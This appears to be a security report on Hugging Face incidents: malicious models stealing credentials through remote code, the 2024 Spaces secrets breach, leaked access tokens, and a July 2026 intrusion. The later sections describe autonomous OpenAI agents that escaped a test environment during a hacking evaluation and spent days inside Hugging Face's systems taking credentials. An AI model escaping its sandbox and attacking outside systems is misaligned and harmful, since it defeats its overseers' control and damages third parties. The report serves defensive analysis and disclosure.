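Hugging Face disabled all five models on November 27 or 28, soon after Malspark published its findings. Düzgün found them online on November 27, and Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported on November 28 that Hugging Face had already disabled them for breaching its content policy. Cornelißen confirmed this the next day by querying the Hub directly. ThreatRoundup's December 2 report seems to conflict with this because it repeated Düzgün's finding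 without mentioning the removal. The models had 2,807 downloads by the time they were disabled, and a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, on November 29.

### A malicious model with no weights

On November 24, JFrog reported a different attack, in which an unidentified person had used an AI agent to build malicious models and publish them on the Hub (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). The agent tested the first model on its own machine, and the model stole the agent's passwords and keys and posted them to the Hub. The leak helped JFrog work out what had made the model.

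The malicious code was in Python files that came with the model. Some legitimate models need their own code, and Hugging Face's transformers library runs it if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" option. The attacker's configuration file directed the library to the malicious code, which ran before the library read any weights. It searched the machine for passwords and access tokens and sent them to a repository that the attacker controlled.

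The first model also included two malicious pickles, which current versions of PyTorch would have blocked. The second, published five hours later, had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to check, and the Hub showed no warning. JFrog had said in 2025 that its scanner also examined configuration files, so the Hub's partners may not have covered this route as well as their announcements suggested.

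Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day. Besides the two models, there were nine that the agent had used for tests and two for collecting stolen data. The last two were empty, and JFrog knew of no real victims.

A safe format for weights could not have prevented this attack, and if the Hub treated every Python file as malware, it would flag legitimate models that need one. ThreatRoundup advises users to read a model's code before turning on the option and then load that exact version, so that they don't run any changes the publisher makes later.

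## The 2024 disclosure of unauthorized access to Spaces secrets

The malicious models that JFrog traced to an AI agent searched for access tokens, which let anyone who holds them act as their owner on the Hub. Developers also store tokens with Hugging Face so their Spaces can use them. In May 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder might have read some of these stored tokens.

### What a Space stores

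A Space often depends on other services. For example, a Space that summarizes documents in any language might download a private model from the Hub, which requires a Hugging Face access token. It might also send each document to a paid translation service, which requires that service's key.

If the developer writes the token and the key into the code of a public Space, anyone can read them. Hugging Face's documentation page *Secrets Scanning* calls this the most common way people expose their secrets. It is safer to save both as secrets in the Space's settings. Hugging Face keeps these out of public view and passes them to the demo when it runs.

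An intruder who copied these two secrets could download the private model and run up a translation bill. Hugging Face issued the token and can revoke it, but has no control over the key. The developer must first learn of the intrusion, then get a new key from the translation company and cancel the old one.

The harm from a stolen token depends on its type, as Hugging Face's *User access tokens* explains. A "read" token opens every repository its owner can read, including private ones and those of the owner's organizations. A "write" token can also change any repository its owner can change. A fine-grained token works only for the resources and actions its owner selects, such as reading one model. If the demo used a write token, the intruder could replace the developer's published models with altered ones, which other people would then download.

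### The post of May 31, 2024

On May 31, 2024, Hugging Face published a post called *Space secrets security update*. The company wrote that earlier that week its team had "detected unauthorized access to our Spaces platform, specifically related to Spaces secrets." It therefore suspected that someone could have accessed some of the secrets.

Hugging Face thus reported the intrusion as fact and the access to particular secrets as a suspicion. Some coverage lost this distinction. Kovacs, in *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack*, kept it in the article but not in the headline. OECD's *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breach Exposes Authentication Secrets* (2024), an entry with a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, treats the exposure as certain.

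Hugging Face had already revoked some of its tokens that were among the secrets and, according to SC Magazine, had emailed their owners before publishing the post. It recommended that users "refresh any key or token" and consider switching to fine-grained tokens.

The words "any key" mattered because, as BTW Media points out, a Space can store credentials for a cloud provider, a payment service or a database. In the passage Heimdal Security reproduced, Hugging Face mentioned emails only to people whose tokens it had revoked. A developer whose Space held only a key for an outside service may have had to learn of the incident from the post or the press.

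The company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement and data-protection authorities. It also pledged to use the incident to strengthen its entire infrastructure. The Stack's *Hugging Face left with split lip* remarked that most business customers would think the company should have done this long before. The article also mentioned the Wiz research from earlier that year but did not connect it to the leak.

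Hugging Face did not say how many users the incident affected, how the intruder got in or what weakness made the breach possible. TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* reports that the company had not answered a request for comment by publication. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* also notes that the company did not give the number of victims.

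First notices normally omit such details because the investigation has only begun, but Hugging Face does not seem to have published them later either. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (August 2024) reviewed the company's defenses and did not mention the incident. Without knowing the cause, users cannot tell whether the repairs addressed it and can only consider what each repair would do against attacks in general.

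### The tokens that users had published themselves

TechTarget called the incident the second exposure of Hugging Face tokens in six months. The first had a very different cause. In November 2023, researchers at Lasso Security, an AI-security company, searched public code on GitHub and the Hub for text that looked like a Hugging Face token, then checked with Hugging Face's servers whether each token worked and what it could do.

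Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reported 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The tokens included 655 with write permission, 77 of which could change an organization's repositories. To prove this, the researchers created a repository called "test" in the account where Meta publishes its Llama models. They could also have changed 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, or copied more than ten thousand private models.

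The owners of these tokens had left them in code that anyone could read, so nobody had to break into Hugging Face to get them. Many owners revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them. In 2024, by contrast, the secrets were in the storage that Hugging Face provides for them, so a developer who had followed all of its advice could still have lost them. Developers could only have limited the damage by using tokens with narrow permissions.

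Lasso found one fault on Hugging Face's side. The company had declared organization tokens obsolete and its own software rejected them, but its servers still accepted them for reading. The researchers used one to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face fixed the fault after Lasso reported it.

### The remedies, and which promises Hugging Face kept

In the 2024 post, Hugging Face listed several improvements it had made "over the past few days" and one it planned.

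Hugging Face had completely removed organization tokens, which it said would make activity easier to trace and audit. If ten colleagues share one token, no one can tell from a log of its use which of them used it, or whether a thief did. Lasso's finding suggests that Hugging Face had done most of this work by the end of 2023. The company appears to have followed through, since its documentation now describes tokens that belong to individual users.

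In June 2026, Hugging Face brought back a kind of credential that organizations own, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Organizations on the Enterprise plan can create "service accounts" for automated programs, and these accounts keep working when an employee leaves. They accept only fine-grained tokens, so each program can have its own token with only the permissions it needs, which avoids the main weakness of a shared token.

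Hugging Face also said it had introduced a key management service for Spaces secrets. Such a service usually stores encryption keys separately from the data they protect and controls which programs can use them, so an intruder who copied the stored secrets would get only encrypted text. Encryption would help much less against an intruder who had taken over a running Space, because the Space needs its secrets in readable form. Hugging Face did not mention the service in its August 2024 review, and outsiders cannot easily check how it works.

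The third improvement was to find more leaked tokens and "proactively invalidate them". Lanyado had asked for something similar and noted that GitHub already revoked its own tokens when someone published them. Hugging Face now runs TruffleHog, a program that searches for secrets, on every change that users upload. If TruffleHog finds a secret and confirms that it works, Hugging Face emails the person responsible.

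In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reported in mid-2026 that Hugging Face automatically and immediately revokes its own tokens only when they appear in public repositories of Enterprise organizations. Other users get only the email, and many do not act on it. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, makes TruffleHog and works with Hugging Face, so it has an interest in both the problem and the solution. But its scan of the Hub's public datasets supports the point, since it found 787 working Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organization.

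About 700 of these came from text that dataset publishers had collected elsewhere, and their owners may not have known they were on the Hub. Another 63 were in the owners' own repositories. The total is not comparable with Lasso's 1,681 because Lasso also searched GitHub and did not examine the contents of every dataset.

Hugging Face could revoke all such tokens as soon as it finds them. This would break some programs that depend on them, but that seems acceptable because a working write token in public view endangers everyone who downloads its owner's models. The company already lets anyone who finds a leaked token cancel it, even without rights over the account, and emails the owner. So far, though, it has only partly kept its promise on leaked tokens.

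Fine-grained tokens were already "the new default" when Hugging Face published the 2024 post. They limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, though they do not make theft less likely. They also take more effort to set up. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) addressed this in July 2026 with ready-made sets of permissions. One of these, "Full Access", gives a token access to almost everything even though the token is still classed as fine-grained.

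Hugging Face has not phased out its older read and write tokens as planned. It intended to do so completely "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything the older ones could. Just over two months later, in its August 2024 review, it called the older tokens "standard". In August 2026 its documentation still offered read and write tokens to anyone creating a token, and recommended fine-grained tokens only for production use, meaning software in regular service.

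Organizations also accept the old tokens by default. According to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, administrators can refuse them only on a paid plan. A free organization therefore cannot require its members to use narrow tokens, even though these are available to users with free accounts. This is a poor feature to charge for, since one member's stolen write token can be used to damage models that the whole organization publishes.

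Another change from June 2026 may do more good than the unfinished phase-out. Developers often use automated systems to test and publish their work, and these systems used to need a stored token. They can now authenticate with Hugging Face at the start of each run and receive a token that soon expires. An intruder who copied the system's stored secrets would not get a Hugging Face token.

### The break-in of July 2026

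Hugging Face disclosed another intrusion on July 16, 2026, in far more detail than it gave in 2024. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a server for processing uploaded data, and that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole attack. Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind it or which AI model the agents used.

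The intruder had reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. The company was still checking whether this included customer or partner data. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It had also checked its published software packages and the application images its systems run on, and found them clean.

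On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts, from a talk by OpenAI, that the company discovered its role when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the affected machines. It replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened its rules on what may run on its servers. It changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, probably because the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. As in 2024, it hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement, though this time it did not mention data-protection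 authorities.

To work out what had happened, Hugging Face used AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

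On July 27, Hugging Face published a much longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), to which OpenAI contributed. It ran to 23 printed pages, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from July 9 to July 13. The agents spent about two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face's systems. The only customer content they reached was solutions to benchmark tests, in five datasets.

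These findings depend on what the investigators could recover. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorized software package does not prove that the agents lacked the access to publish one. Likewise, finding no sign of bulk copying in the logs does not prove that nothing left the company. Still, Hugging Face showed readers the basis for its conclusions by giving the dates, the number of actions and the source of its evidence, and it offered nothing comparable in 2024.

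### How the two disclosures compare

Hugging Face published its first notice of the 2024 intrusion within days of detecting it, and its first notice of the 2026 attack three days after the last attacker action it recovered. It followed up 11 days later and disclosed when the 2026 attack had begun. Nobody outside the company knows how long the 2024 intruder had access.

The 2024 and 2026 disclosures differ most in what Hugging Face said about the cause. In its first post about the 2026 incident, the company identified the access route and said it had closed it. One of its servers had run code that came with a stranger's upload, as can happen with pickle files. Other companies that process uploaded datasets could therefore check their own systems for the same weakness. The 2024 post listed repairs without explaining what had gone wrong, so they could learn very little from it.

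The 2024 disclosure, though shorter, may have described the more serious incident for ordinary users. The secrets involved belonged to users and could give access to their accounts at other companies, while the credentials in the 2026 incident belonged to Hugging Face's services. This can't be confirmed because Hugging Face never said how many secrets the 2024 intruder could have read.

Hugging Face's advice to users reflected this difference. In 2024 it told them to replace any key or token, including those for outside services, and to consider switching to fine-grained tokens. In 2026 it recommended replacing Hugging Face access tokens as a precaution and reviewing recent account activity, and it promised to contact any affected customers and partners directly. A developer who used Spaces in 2024 and received no email still cannot tell whether the intruder read their secrets, so anyone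 who has not replaced a key from that time should do so.
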